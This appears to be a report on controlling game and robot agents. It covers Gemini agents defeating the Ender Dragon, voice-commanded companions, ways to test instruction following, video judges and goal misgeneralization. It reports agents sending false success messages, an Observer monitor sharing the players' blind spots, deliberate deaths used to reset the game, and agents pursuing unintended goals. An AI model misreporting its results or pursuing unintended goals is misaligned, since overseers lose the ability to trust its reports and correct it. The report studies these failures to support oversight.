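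Voyager's mistakes mostly came from incorrect information about the game. The curriculum sometimes included making a copper sword, which didn't exist, and some programs used cobblestone as fuel, which the game didn't allow. The copy of GPT-4 that judged results once failed to recognize spider string as evidence that the player had killed a spider. Wrongly rejecting a success only wastes time, but if the judge wrongly accepted a failed program, Voyager would store it and might build later programs on it.

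### Four agents and the Ender Dragon

Three years later, the same library supported a much longer task. In October 2026 Faldor and colleagues reported that four agents built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had killed the Ender Dragon, the monster that players traditionally defeat to finish *Minecraft*. Reaching the dragon takes many steps that depend on each other. Players need iron tools, a portal to an underworld called the Nether, and materials from two dangerous kinds of creature there. They use these materials to make twelve Eyes of Ender, which open a hidden underground portal to the End, where the dragon lives.

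The agents received one paragraph of instructions about the game. Their objective was to defeat the dragon, starting in a newly generated world, and this was "the only criterion". They could use any means within the rules of survival mode and divide the work as they liked. They also had general instructions for every environment, including to check the result of each action, write reusable tools, keep shared notes and report honestly. The researchers supplied no strategy, curriculum or skill library.

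Each agent wrote a short program, such as one to walk to a given place and mine all the iron nearby. Mineflayer ran it, and the agent read the text that came back before writing the next one. Half of the programs finished within 33.5 seconds. Each player had a program running only about 40 percent of the time, because the agent spent the rest reading, thinking and writing. That pace would be too slow for most action games.

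The team divided up the work within 15 minutes and lit a portal to the Nether after 1 hour 42 minutes. Bringing back one of the materials then took more than six hours, partly because an agent called janesick burned to death while carrying twelve units of it.

To find the underground portal, janesick used a calculation that few human players would do by hand. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the portal, so janesick threw two from different places and recorded each flight every 50 milliseconds. If the throws start at points P₁ and P₂ and the eyes fly in directions U₁ and U₂, the portal should lie where

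P₁ + t₁U₁ = P₂ + t₂U₂.

These are two equations, one for each map coordinate, with the distances t₁ and t₂ as the unknowns. The program solved them and gave a point 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and 43 metres from the actual portal room.

The fight in the End took nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, an agent called auratian pointed out that crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. The agents stacked dirt to climb beside each pillar and broke all ten crystals. The dragon died 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program started. By then the agents had written 2,783 programs, 22 percent of which ended in an error, and had died 605 times.

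The objective did not penalize dying. A player who dies drops its belongings and returns to its bed, and the agents sometimes died on purpose. When the dragon got stuck, all four jumped into the void within six minutes of each other so that the game would unload the empty End and reset the dragon. Human players also die on purpose to get home quickly, and the instructions allowed it. But someone who typed "defeat the Ender Dragon" expecting a careful expedition would have been surprised by the deliberate deaths.

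Faldor and colleagues describe one run, the first they launched, so it doesn't show how often the same team of agents would succeed. They set the game to Easy, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill. Mineflayer also gave the agents information that a human player couldn't see, including the location of blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, and a plugin planned their routes. Gemini 4 Argon had already learned a great deal about *Minecraft* and Mineflayer from its training data, so the run doesn't test how the agents would perform in an unfamiliar game.

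Two community projects had also reported killing the dragon shortly before. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent played on Normal difficulty with 37 high-level *Minecraft* tools. The other used a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty. The Gemini agents had only the standard library and its route planner, and wrote everything else. The model calls up to the win cost about $520 at list prices.

### The complete log and a false report

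The researchers recorded every program and its output, every chat message and the server log, so they could check that the dragon was dead without relying on the agents' reports. The log includes the achievement the game awards for killing the dragon, and none of the programs used server commands, which could have allowed cheating.

A fifth Gemini 4 Argon agent, the Observer, followed the run without playing. Its instructions were to check the players' claims against the record and report any invented results or exploited flaws in the test. It was to step in only if the environment broke, and never over the players' strategy. It reported no cheating, and the researchers found none in the sample of logs they reviewed by hand. However, the Observer and the players were copies of the same model, so it may have been prone to overlook the same things they did.

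The players did make at least one false report. A program written by auratian told the team about a success that hadn't happened. Two minutes later auratian took it back, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch". In other words, part of the program sent the message without first checking the result. A simplified program with this fault might be:

```
attack the crystal
send "Crystal destroyed" to the chat
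```

An announcement that an agent writes in advance may turn out to be false. A correct program would look for the crystal after the attack and send the message only if the crystal was gone. In another case, one second after burning to death, janesick reported returning with twelve units of blaze powder. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. The players made both corrections. Mineflayer doesn't prevent a program from sending a false message, so a reader of the chat still needs the server log to check what happened.

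### Spoken orders in commercial shooting games

A companion in a shooting game can't pause to write a program while someone is firing at the player. Commercial developers have therefore kept the behaviour trees of the 2000s for fast reactions and added language models to choose what the trees should do.

*F.A.C.U.L.* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion that players command by voice in Tencent's shooting game *Arena Breakout: Infinite*. Players of such games usually pick an order like "attack" or "retreat" from a wheel on the screen, which gives them no way to name a target. One of the paper's examples of a spoken order is "Hold position at the red door, I will grab the loot". The system splits this into two parts, labelling the first as a movement order with "the red door" as the target and the second as something the player will do.

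The system then has to find the door, a step at which the *Quake III* bot would have failed. The game stores a label, position and size for each object, and the system looks for labels similar to the player's words. If it finds too few, it compares the words with pictures of the objects. Finally, it ranks the candidates by distance and direction from the player.

Two models interpret the orders. A small network based on BERT handles most of them quickly, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters handles those for which the small network's confidence is low. The larger model writes a few lines of Python that call fixed functions such as `move`, `attack` and `open_door`, each of which runs a behaviour tree.

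The arrangement works only if the small network is unsure at the right times. Networks are often confident about sentences unlike any they were trained on, so Wei and colleagues included orders the network couldn't handle in its training and rewarded it for doubt. Simplified, training reduces

L = −mean[w ln p(correct label)] − λ mean[H(p)], with H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The first average covers the orders the network should handle, and the weight w gives rare labels more influence. The second covers the orders it shouldn't handle, and λ sets how much they count. H is the entropy, which is highest when the network spreads its probability evenly. With four labels, probabilities of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent give an entropy of 0.17, while 25 percent each gives 1.39. The loss is therefore lower when the network favours no label for an order it shouldn't handle.

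The researchers tested this on 2,550 orders from players. With ordinary BERT as the small network, the system passed 229 orders to the larger model and interpreted 83.1 percent correctly. With the retrained network, it passed on 402, and accuracy rose to 88.6 percent. When the system also had to find the right object, it took about 0.6 seconds and got 87.2 percent of orders right, leaving enough errors for a player to notice in a firefight.

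Wei and colleagues asked 24 players to compare F.A.C.U.L. with the command wheel, with random human teammates and with playing alone. The players rated F.A.C.U.L. best for accurate execution of orders and for interaction, and ranked the wheel last on most questions. All of them played often and had used F.A.C.U.L. before, so they may have liked it more than newcomers would. The study recorded their preferences but not how many orders each method carried out.

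*Adaptive Command* (2025) describes a research system for the strategy game *StarCraft II* in which the player talks to a language model. The model adjusts settings in a behaviour tree, and the tree issues the game's commands.

Krafton, the South Korean company behind the shooting game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, has tested a companion called PUBG Ally with many players. According to NVIDIA, which supplies some of its models, a behaviour tree handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions in combat, while language and speech models on the player's own computer interpret orders and make slower decisions. The developers needed many attempts to find the right way to divide the work between the two. According to an interview published by NVIDIA, Ally receives the player's voice and the live state of the game as inputs, so it doesn't have to work out from the picture where the enemies are.

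A public beta ran from 17 June to 1 July 2026 and produced nearly 39,000 sessions (Luo, Li and colleagues, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, 2026). The session count shows that the design can run outside a laboratory, but it doesn't measure how often Ally did what players asked. In an iNews24 article published after the beta, Krafton's head of AI research for games said that players dislike bots that play too well (Kwak Min-gu, 2026). Krafton is developing Ally at several skill levels, from a stand-in that fills an empty place to a teammate as good as a person, and plans a version that takes in more than speech and text. The company is scheduled to give a talk in November on lessons from the live deployment (AI and Games Conference, *From NPCs to Teammates*, 2026).

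Ubisoft's Teammates is at an earlier stage. Ubisoft (2025) presented it as a playable experiment in which the player enters an enemy base with two armed companions, Sofia and Pablo. The player starts unarmed and has to tell them where to take cover, whom to attack and when. A third character, Jaspar, has no body but can highlight enemies, change settings or pause the game when asked. The writers no longer script every line. They set the character's motives and the facts of the story, which the narrative director calls "fences", and the model generates dialogue within those limits.

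These restrictions limit what a character may say and want. Ubisoft's announcement doesn't explain how an order becomes an action or what happens when a companion can't carry one out. A few hundred people had played Teammates in a closed test by November 2025, but Luo and colleagues found no controlled study of the results. A year later, Ubisoft turned the team into a subsidiary called Motherbrain (Gamereactor, *Ubisoft founds Motherbrain, a studio dedicated to generative AI in games*, 2026). It will work on characters with memory and on AI "game masters" that manage large worlds, and may supply tools to other companies.

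### Darth Vader's first morning in *Fortnite*

A fixed list of actions doesn't limit what a character says. On 16 May 2025 Epic Games added Darth Vader, the *Star Wars* villain, to its shooting game *Fortnite*. Players could talk to him, and he answered in an artificial version of the late James Earl Jones's voice. Epic used Google's Gemini and technology from the voice company ElevenLabs, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*.

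Fortnite's Darth Vader update went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time. By 8:30, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), people were sharing a clip of the streamer Loserfruit swearing at Vader while asking what he ate. Vader repeated her swear words as he scolded her for them. ELIZA also reused people's words in its replies, but a programmer had written each of its patterns and could look up which one had produced a reply.

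Epic told a reporter that it had released a fix within 30 minutes and that the swearing shouldn't happen again. Players also got the character to use racist and homophobic slurs, and Epic issued fixes for that too, according to PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025). Epic could block particular words once it knew about them, but before the launch it had no complete list of the sentences the character might say.

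Luo and colleagues class Vader as a feature players interact with, not a character they direct in combat, so his launch provides little evidence about spoken orders. It does show how quickly a large number of players will find inputs that a developer missed. If those players had been able to make him write programs as well as sentences, the damage would have depended on which functions the programs could call.

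### What an overseer can read in a program

A person overseeing an agent learns little from a list of key presses, because "hold W for two seconds" could be part of walking to the red door or walking past it. A command such as "go to the red door" gives the destination before the agent moves, so the person can flag a problem, or a program can do so automatically. In the game IF:CARGO, which Luo and colleagues describe, players state rules in their own words, a language model translates them into a limited set of commands, and the game checks each command before executing it.

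The overseer can also search programs for things that shouldn't be there. Faldor and colleagues could report that none of the 2,839 programs in the full session, including those after the win, made a network request. They also set limits that don't depend on anyone reading the code. Whatever the agent wrote, a program in the game could control only its own player and could not write files or start other software.

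Some faults are also easier to repair in a readable program. Once auratian found the unguarded branch, the fix was to add a check. Another agent, gyldenia, discovered a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function 19 minutes into the run and warned the others. A small function containing the fix later appeared in 655 programs. Correcting a policy that outputs key presses would normally take further training, and the developers would have to test whether the correction had worked.

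But someone has to read the programs. The Gemini team started a new one every 35 seconds on average for more than a day. The researchers could watch live, but no person approved each program before it ran, so the log was mostly useful for checking afterwards.

An overseer who read only the newest program would also miss data and code that remained active from earlier ones. The agents kept 146 such pieces active between programs, including a loop that kept a player afloat in water. Code from a program that had run out of time could carry on in the background, and the agents wrote a counter to make it stop.

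Each command leaves some details to other software. "Go to the red door" doesn't specify the route, which the pathfinding plugin chooses when the program runs. In F.A.C.U.L., the command can be correct while the search picks the wrong door, just as the *Minecraft* building assistant could mistake a wall for a window. A behaviour tree then controls how the companion moves and shoots.

The agent's reasons are even harder to work out. A program that makes a player jump into the void looks like a mistake to someone who doesn't know that the team wants to reset the dragon. The chat and shared notes explain the plan, but the model wrote those too, and they can be wrong, as auratian's false report shows. The overseer can read exactly which commands the agent has issued but still has to infer what it will write next.

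## How to tell whether an instruction was followed

A scripted game can check an order such as "guard the red door" against its own records, but many free-form instructions have no matching record. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot". A game may store the position of every rock, but it has no variable for whether the rocks mark a spot, so a person or another program has to judge the result.

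Even if that judgement is correct, it doesn't show that the agent acted on the words.

### Doing the obvious thing

Abi Raad and colleagues describe a scene that contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot. The instruction is to cut the carrot on the board, but an agent could guess the task from the objects and succeed without using the instruction. The heating steps in the household benchmark ALFRED had the same weakness.

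Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace the problem to training recordings in which each scene nearly always comes with the same instruction. They express it as a bound:

I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene).

H is the uncertainty about the instruction once the scene is known. I is the information that the instruction and the action share once the scene is known. Suppose half of the recordings in the carrot kitchen come with "cut the carrot" and half with "put the knife away". H is then 1 bit. If 95 percent come with "cut the carrot", H falls to 0.29 bits, and if all of them do, it is zero. When H is zero, the recorded actions can't vary with the words, so a network can learn to copy them without using the words.

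To test this, Lian and colleagues trained a network that controls a simulated robot, once with instructions and once with pictures alone. These are the success rates on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks:

| Group of tasks | With instructions | Pictures alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long groups, each scene belongs to a single task. In the Goal group, one scene can have several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, so the network without instructions could only guess. The 97.4 percent on the Goal tasks is therefore good evidence that the network follows instructions, but the 98.8 percent on the Object tasks is almost no evidence either way.

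### Tests that depend on the words

The most direct way to tell whether an agent followed an instruction is to give it several different instructions from the same starting point, such as "guard the red door" in one attempt and "guard the blue door" in the next.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested robot agents trained on LIBERO by keeping the familiar scenes but asking for a different task that was possible there. One agent, π0.5, had succeeded 96.9 percent of the time on the original tasks. It carried out the new instructions 13.2 percent of the time and did the old task instead 60.9 percent of the time. Another, OpenVLA-OFT, carried out the new instructions 0.4 percent of the time and did the old task 78.6 percent of the time.

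Some of these failures were due to clumsiness. Fang and colleagues separately counted how often the robot's gripper touched the object named in the instruction, and π0.5 did so 30.8 percent of the time, more than twice as often as it finished the task. But the old task also distracted the agents. When the researchers removed the object that the old task used from one group of 15 tasks and left the instructions unchanged, average success across three agents rose from 20 to 40 percent.

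An agent can also use the words without connecting them to what it sees. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes robot agents that use the instruction only to select a familiar movement. If "go to the red door" always meant turning left during training, such an agent might still turn left after someone moved the door. Testers can detect this by moving the objects.

Distractors, extra objects that the agent should leave alone, are another remedy. In many of SIMA's tests in research environments, touching a distractor counted as an immediate failure. Without that rule, an agent that lifted every object in the room would eventually lift the correct one. With four objects to choose from, the rule cuts that agent's success rate from 100 to 25 percent.

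Interrupting an agent with a new goal, as Abi Raad and colleagues did with SIMA, also helps show whether it is following instructions. An agent that guesses its task from the scene will tend to fail this test, because the scene looks much the same before and after the interruption. The main results in the SIMA paper don't include a separate success rate for this test.

Finally, researchers can train a comparison agent on the same recordings without the instructions. Abi Raad and colleagues did this for SIMA, and the comparison agent did much worse in every environment. On the *No Man's Sky* tasks that experienced players also attempted, the success rates were:

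| Player | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Experienced people | 60% |
| SIMA | 34% |
| SIMA's design, trained without language | 11% |

The agent without language probably passed some tasks by accident, since one of the simpler instructions was "walk forward", which an agent may do anyway. If that agent's 11 percent is the score for ignoring the user, SIMA's 34 percent covered 23 of the 49 points between that and the human score of 60 percent, or slightly less than half.

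The human score was low partly because the judges were strict. They failed any player who did something irrelevant first, such as a person who was told to recharge a mining beam but opened the starship menu first. Nobody told the judges that some of the videos showed people.

Removing the instructions from a trained agent's input is easier than training a second agent without instructions, but the result is harder to interpret. When Fang and colleagues did this on the original LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1 percent of the time, and an agent called π0 succeeded 18.5 percent of the time. OpenVLA-OFT therefore often didn't need the instructions. π0 may have relied on them, or the empty instruction may only have disrupted its behavior.

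### What each measure costs and misses

Researchers also have to decide how to score each attempt. They have five main options:

| Measure | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state of the game | Low per test, once someone has written the condition | Commercial games seldom expose it |
| Text on the screen | Low per test, once someone has written the check | Covers only what the game announces |
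| Human raters | High | Raters are slow and sometimes disagree |
| Prediction of recorded actions | Very low | Only weakly related to success |
| A model that watches the video | Low to moderate | Its errors vary with the task |

A condition that reads the internal state gives the same answer every time, but the programmer may have written the wrong condition. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed runs of OpenRUA, a system that writes programs for robots. In about a quarter of those runs, the coded condition required something the instruction hadn't mentioned, or contradicted the instruction.

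Reading on-screen text works well in games that display many messages. *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim* show one when a player collects a resource or enters certain areas, so a program that reads the screen can tell whether an agent followed "mine carbon" or "collect raspberries". It can't do this for "make a pile of rocks", because no message appears for that.

The easiest test is how well the agent predicts recorded human actions, because it doesn't require running the game. Researchers set aside some recordings of human play and check how much probability the agent assigns to the keys the person pressed. Abi Raad and colleagues found that this probability was at most weakly related to success beyond the most basic skills.

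An agent can score well at predicting recorded actions and still fail to follow the instruction. One reason, according to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, is that most recorded steps matter very little. Suppose a player does nothing for 99 steps of a 100-step recording and grasps a cup in the other. Agent A assigns a probability of 99 percent to each pause and 1 percent to the grasp. Agent B assigns 90 percent to every recorded action, including the grasp. The average log probability is −0.056 for A and −0.105 for B, so A gets the better score, although it would almost never pick up the cup.

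Lian and colleagues found a large gap of this kind. When they trained on recordings of real robots, their network without instructions had a prediction error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the network with instructions. Yet the network without instructions succeeded almost 0 percent of the time in a simulator that looked different from the recordings.

People can judge the widest range of tasks. For SIMA, Abi Raad and colleagues used judges who had played the game for at least 16 hours, and usually had five of them rate each video.

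### The Standardised Test Suite

The Playhouse team at DeepMind considered live sessions with people the best test. But testing an agent this way took about 2,200 five-minute episodes on average, or more than 180 hours of play. The people also chose their own instructions, so each agent was tested on a different set.

In 2022 the team introduced the Standardised Test Suite to make testing faster and fairer. They chose 160 situations from recordings of people playing together, ten in each of 16 categories such as lifting objects and answering yes-or-no questions. None of these recordings was in the training data. A test then runs as follows:

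1. The program replays the start of a recording and makes the agent repeat what the person did.
2. At a fixed point, usually around the time of the instruction, the agent takes over.
3. The program saves a video of what the agent does next.
4. A person watches the video and marks the first moment of success or failure.

Each agent gets ten attempts at every situation, for a total of 1,600 videos. In one situation, the setter typed "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". One agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a nearby cushion with it. A viewer can see that the agent responded to part of the instruction, which a failure score alone would not show.

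The researchers compared the suite with live sessions by ranking their agents on both and calculating Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Identical rankings give a value of 1. If there are five agents and two neighbours swap places, ρ is 0.9. The results were:

| Measure | Rank correlation with live sessions |
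|---|---|
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 |
| Scripted tasks with coded success conditions | 0.64 |
| Prediction of recorded actions | 0.46 |

The suite also took less than a sixth as much human time as live sessions. It is a good way to choose between agents, though with a correlation of 0.81 it still ranks some of them in the wrong order. Most of the agents compared were variants of a single design, MIA, so the suite might agree less well with live sessions if the agents differed more.

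The raters also made mistakes, with a balanced accuracy close to 90 percent on a set of reference videos. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes a rater accepts and the share of failures the rater rejects, so a rater who guesses scores 50 percent.

These mistakes affected the human scores. The average person succeeded in about 73 percent of the situations, while experts got close to 100 percent. When the researchers reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures, they attributed only 59 to the players, who in 25 cases hadn't tried. The other 41 came from the rating: 11 were plain mistakes, 15 were ambiguous cases, and in 15 the rater was too strict, for example rejecting a row of potted plants because some were lying on their sides. An agent that scores 73 percent on this suite has therefore matched a human average that was lowered by some inattentive players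 and unfair ratings.

For comparison, the team also tested an agent that couldn't see. It failed nearly all the instructions but answered the questions reasonably well, because many of them have only a few plausible answers. Without this test, the team might have overestimated how well its other agents used what they saw in the room.

The suite can't test a real conversation, because the setter stays silent once the agent takes over. The method also requires restoring the virtual house to the exact state captured in the recording. Abi Raad and colleagues point out that this is difficult in games that weren't designed for repeated tests.

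### Stricter rules for SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* describes three changes that made the automatic tests harder to pass by accident:

- Where it makes sense, the text that signals success has to stay on the screen for several seconds. An agent that presses keys at random might open the right menu for a moment, but it is unlikely to stop there.
- On some tasks, the agent can make only a limited number of actions after it has finished. An agent that collects the berries and carries on running fails.
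- More tasks come in chains, where the agent gets each instruction after completing the one before and has to complete them all.

The limit on actions after finishing matters especially for controllability, because an agent that doesn't recognize when it has finished may undo its own work or miss the start of the next instruction.

Because the new tests are harder, SIMA scores lower on them than it did in its own paper. Comparing its 34 percent from 2024 with a percentage for SIMA 2 therefore doesn't measure progress. The finding that SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often is sound because the researchers ran both agents on the new tests.

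### Models that judge videos

Human raters are too slow to score the thousands of attempts that a learning agent makes, so researchers increasingly use a vision-language model instead. For example, a Gemini model scored SIMA 2's practice in new games. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check what robots have done, finds that human judgements and explicit criteria are more credible, but learned judges are cheaper and easier to use at scale.

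*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could judge whether a robot's attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 recordings of real and simulated robots from 14 sources. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77 percent, which means roughly one wrong verdict in four. It is a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better.

Accuracy depended mostly on what the judge had to see. The models did well when an object had clearly moved, but no model exceeded 60 percent on assembly tasks, where success might depend on whether a small part was fully inserted. All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than most of the general-purpose ones. A majority vote of the three best judges hardly improved accuracy. Cropping the video to the part that decided the outcome raised the best judge's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

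When the evidence was ambiguous, these models tended to report success, but other judges make the opposite mistake. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a world model for robots, includes a check of its video judge on 100 clips that people had already labelled. The judge rejected 90 percent of the failures but recognized only 66 percent of the successes. If an agent's true success rate is *p*, such a judge would on average report

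0.66*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*).

| True success rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 60% |

The judge would make a poor agent look better than it is and a good one look worse. Researchers who know the error rates can solve the formula to estimate *p*, but only if those rates stay the same for the new videos, and they often don't. The balanced accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash in *FailBench* ranged from 60 to 90 percent depending on where the videos came from.

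It can help to give the judge a list of the agent's actions as well as a video. In *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to judge about 2,000 attempts at two-part household tasks in the simulator behind ALFRED. With video alone, the judge recognized 35.5 percent of the successes. When it also received the list of actions and a timestamp for each frame, it recognized 63.8 percent, and it accepted fewer than 1 percent of the failures. Testers of game agents could do the same, since they normally have a log of key presses.

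Kim and colleagues then used the judge's scores as rewards for training an agent. Its average success rate was 57.8 percent. The rate was 75.3 percent when the rewards came from the simulator's own records, and 3.0 percent when they came from a simpler program that only compared the final picture with the instruction.

Coded checks also did better than a video judge in *SWE-Game* (2026), a study of games programmed by AI agents. People labelled 1,200 behaviours in 100 games as correct or defective. Checks that ran the game's code had a balanced accuracy of 92.6 percent, against about 78.4 percent for a model that judged from video. The study tested whether the games worked, not whether a character obeyed a player, but it shows how much a judge can miss by seeing only the screen.

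Writing such checks isn't practical for thousands of different games. In *PlaySuite*, Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) tested agents in 5,734 games and had a model rate their progress on a five-level scale, from none to completing the game. On 60 videos, the model and a human rater were within one level of each other 90.4 percent of the time, compared with 93.0 percent for two human raters. This is a lenient standard, since two raters picking levels at random would be that close 52 percent of the time. The scale also measures progress in the game, not obedience, so an agent told to wait by the door would get a high score if it finished the level instead.

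## How predictable scripted and learned agents are

A success rate shows how often an agent followed instructions in a test. Someone about to give an order wants to know what the agent will do this time. That depends on three separate properties, all of which people call predictability:

- **Repeatability:** the agent does the same thing when it gets the same order in the same situation.
- **Foreseeability:** a person can say in advance what the agent will do.
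- **Stability:** the agent's behaviour stays the same when the wording or the scene changes slightly.

An agent can have one of these without the others. For example, the *Quake III* bot's response to a patrol order ending in "and back" was repeatable but hard for a new player to foresee.

### Giving the same order twice

A scripted character acts exactly the same way each time the game is in the same state, provided the code uses no random numbers. Many games use them, for example to vary a character's aim. A developer can still reproduce a run by fixing the seed, the number from which the program calculates its random sequence.

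Learned agents usually have some randomness built in. Many sample each action from a list of probabilities. Two recent robot agents, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, instead start with random noise and turn it into a short series of movements, as Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) explain in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* In training, a program mixes noise *x*₀ with a recorded movement *x*₁:

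*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁.

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network learns to predict *x*₁ − *x*₀, the change that leads from the noise to the movement, given the picture and the instruction. When the robot is in use, the network starts from new noise each time and uses its predictions to turn that noise into a movement, so the same instruction can produce different movements.

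Researchers can fix the seed here too, at least in a simulator. In a commercial game that keeps running while the agent computes, a short delay can change the next image the agent receives, causing two runs with the same seed to diverge.

### Counting and sampling

Suppose Will, the scripted sentry, accepts 20 orders and his program has eight states, such as guarding, chasing and resting. That makes 20 × 8 = 160 cases. A tester who spends one minute on each case can try them all in less than three hours and then knows what Will does in every one.

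This works only if nothing else affects the result. If ten yes-or-no conditions also matter, such as whether the door is locked, the number of cases rises to 160 × 2¹⁰, or 163,840. A program could still check them all, and a programmer who reads the code may find that most of the conditions do not affect most of the orders.

No such list exists for free text. The 600 words of the text adventure *Suspended* can form about 78 trillion five-word strings. Even if only one in a million made sense, there would be 78 million orders to try in each situation, so a tester has to take a sample.

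If an agent fails with probability *p*, it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A learned sentry could pass the same 160 tests that covered everything Will can do and still have a failure rate of nearly 2 percent. Lowering that upper bound to 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

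The bound also applies only to cases like those in the sample. If every tester typed "guard the red door" in a castle with one red door, 3,000 successes are no evidence of how the agent would respond to "keep an eye on the red door", or to the original instruction in a castle with two red doors.

Small failure rates matter more over long tasks. If an agent completes each step 90 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a ten-step task with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. To complete the whole task 90 percent of the time, it would need to complete each step about 99 percent of the time.

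### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Testing an agent on familiar cases can miss goal misgeneralization, a failure in which the agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) points out that this can happen even when the designers specified the goal correctly.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on *CoinRun*, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generated many different levels but always put the coin at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

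The reward in the *CoastRunners* boat race was faulty, whereas this one matched what the researchers wanted. But getting the coin and going right earned the same points in every training level, so training did not favour the intended goal. Someone who had watched the agent finish a thousand of those levels would have confidently predicted that it would go for the coin.

The agent might also have learned to go to the wall at the end of each level. To check, the researchers let it pass through the wall, and it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall, so an engineer relying on it would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

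Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This fix is easy, but only for designers who already suspect that the agent may confuse the coin with the direction.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it shared the world with an expert that visited them correctly, so following the expert earned reward. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed this partner just as capably, even though it could observe its negative rewards. Langosco and colleagues had fixed the coin's position on purpose, but this failure arose "in the wild", according to *more examples of goal misgeneralization*. It is therefore better evidence that ordinary training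 can produce such agents by accident.

Newer work suggests that engineers can foresee some of this behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of them then had a second round of training with another object. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice as

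P(A rather than B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ turns the difference into a probability. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes were therefore fairly consistent. Preferences from the first round of training often survived the second, and the researchers could predict many choices from an agent's training history alone.

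These patterns may not hold for other agents. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents' choices generally depended more on an object's shape than its colour. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem, which matched only the colour, 89 percent of the time.

More varied training doesn't always stop agents from learning unintended goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained in randomly varied grid worlds still learned them. Agents did better when training concentrated on worlds where they fell furthest short of the best possible score, but this method wasn't completely reliable either.

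All these agents were small, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many of the known examples depend on very simple systems. One of Langosco's agents, which earned points by opening chests, went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need before opening the last chest. The paper argues that any current language model could explain why that is a mistake.

The objection is a good reason not to assume that a large model will fail in the same way, but a model that can explain a mistake may still make it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always fetched a key when it needed one to unlock a door. A key still affected its behaviour when there was no door, possibly because keys usually mean progress in games. This error is much milder than ignoring the coin. The *International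 AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin experiment to illustrate how AI systems can acquire unintended goals, and states that developers can't fully predict or control how a model will behave.

### Replacing or removing the instruction

The *CoinRun* agent took no instructions, but telling a language-conditioned agent to get the coin might not avoid the problem. That agent may have learned to guess its task from the scene, much as the *CoinRun* agent learned to go in one direction instead of to the coin.

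Besides their LIBERO comparison, Lian and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated tasks for a humanoid robot. An agent trained with instructions succeeded 47.8 percent of the time, compared with 44.6 percent for one trained without them.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran a stricter test like Fang and colleagues', with new orders in familiar LIBERO scenes. Each new order named a different object that was visible and within reach. They ran a similar test with real robots. The table shows which object the agents went for:

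| Agent | Object named in the new instruction | Object from the old instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 86.5% |
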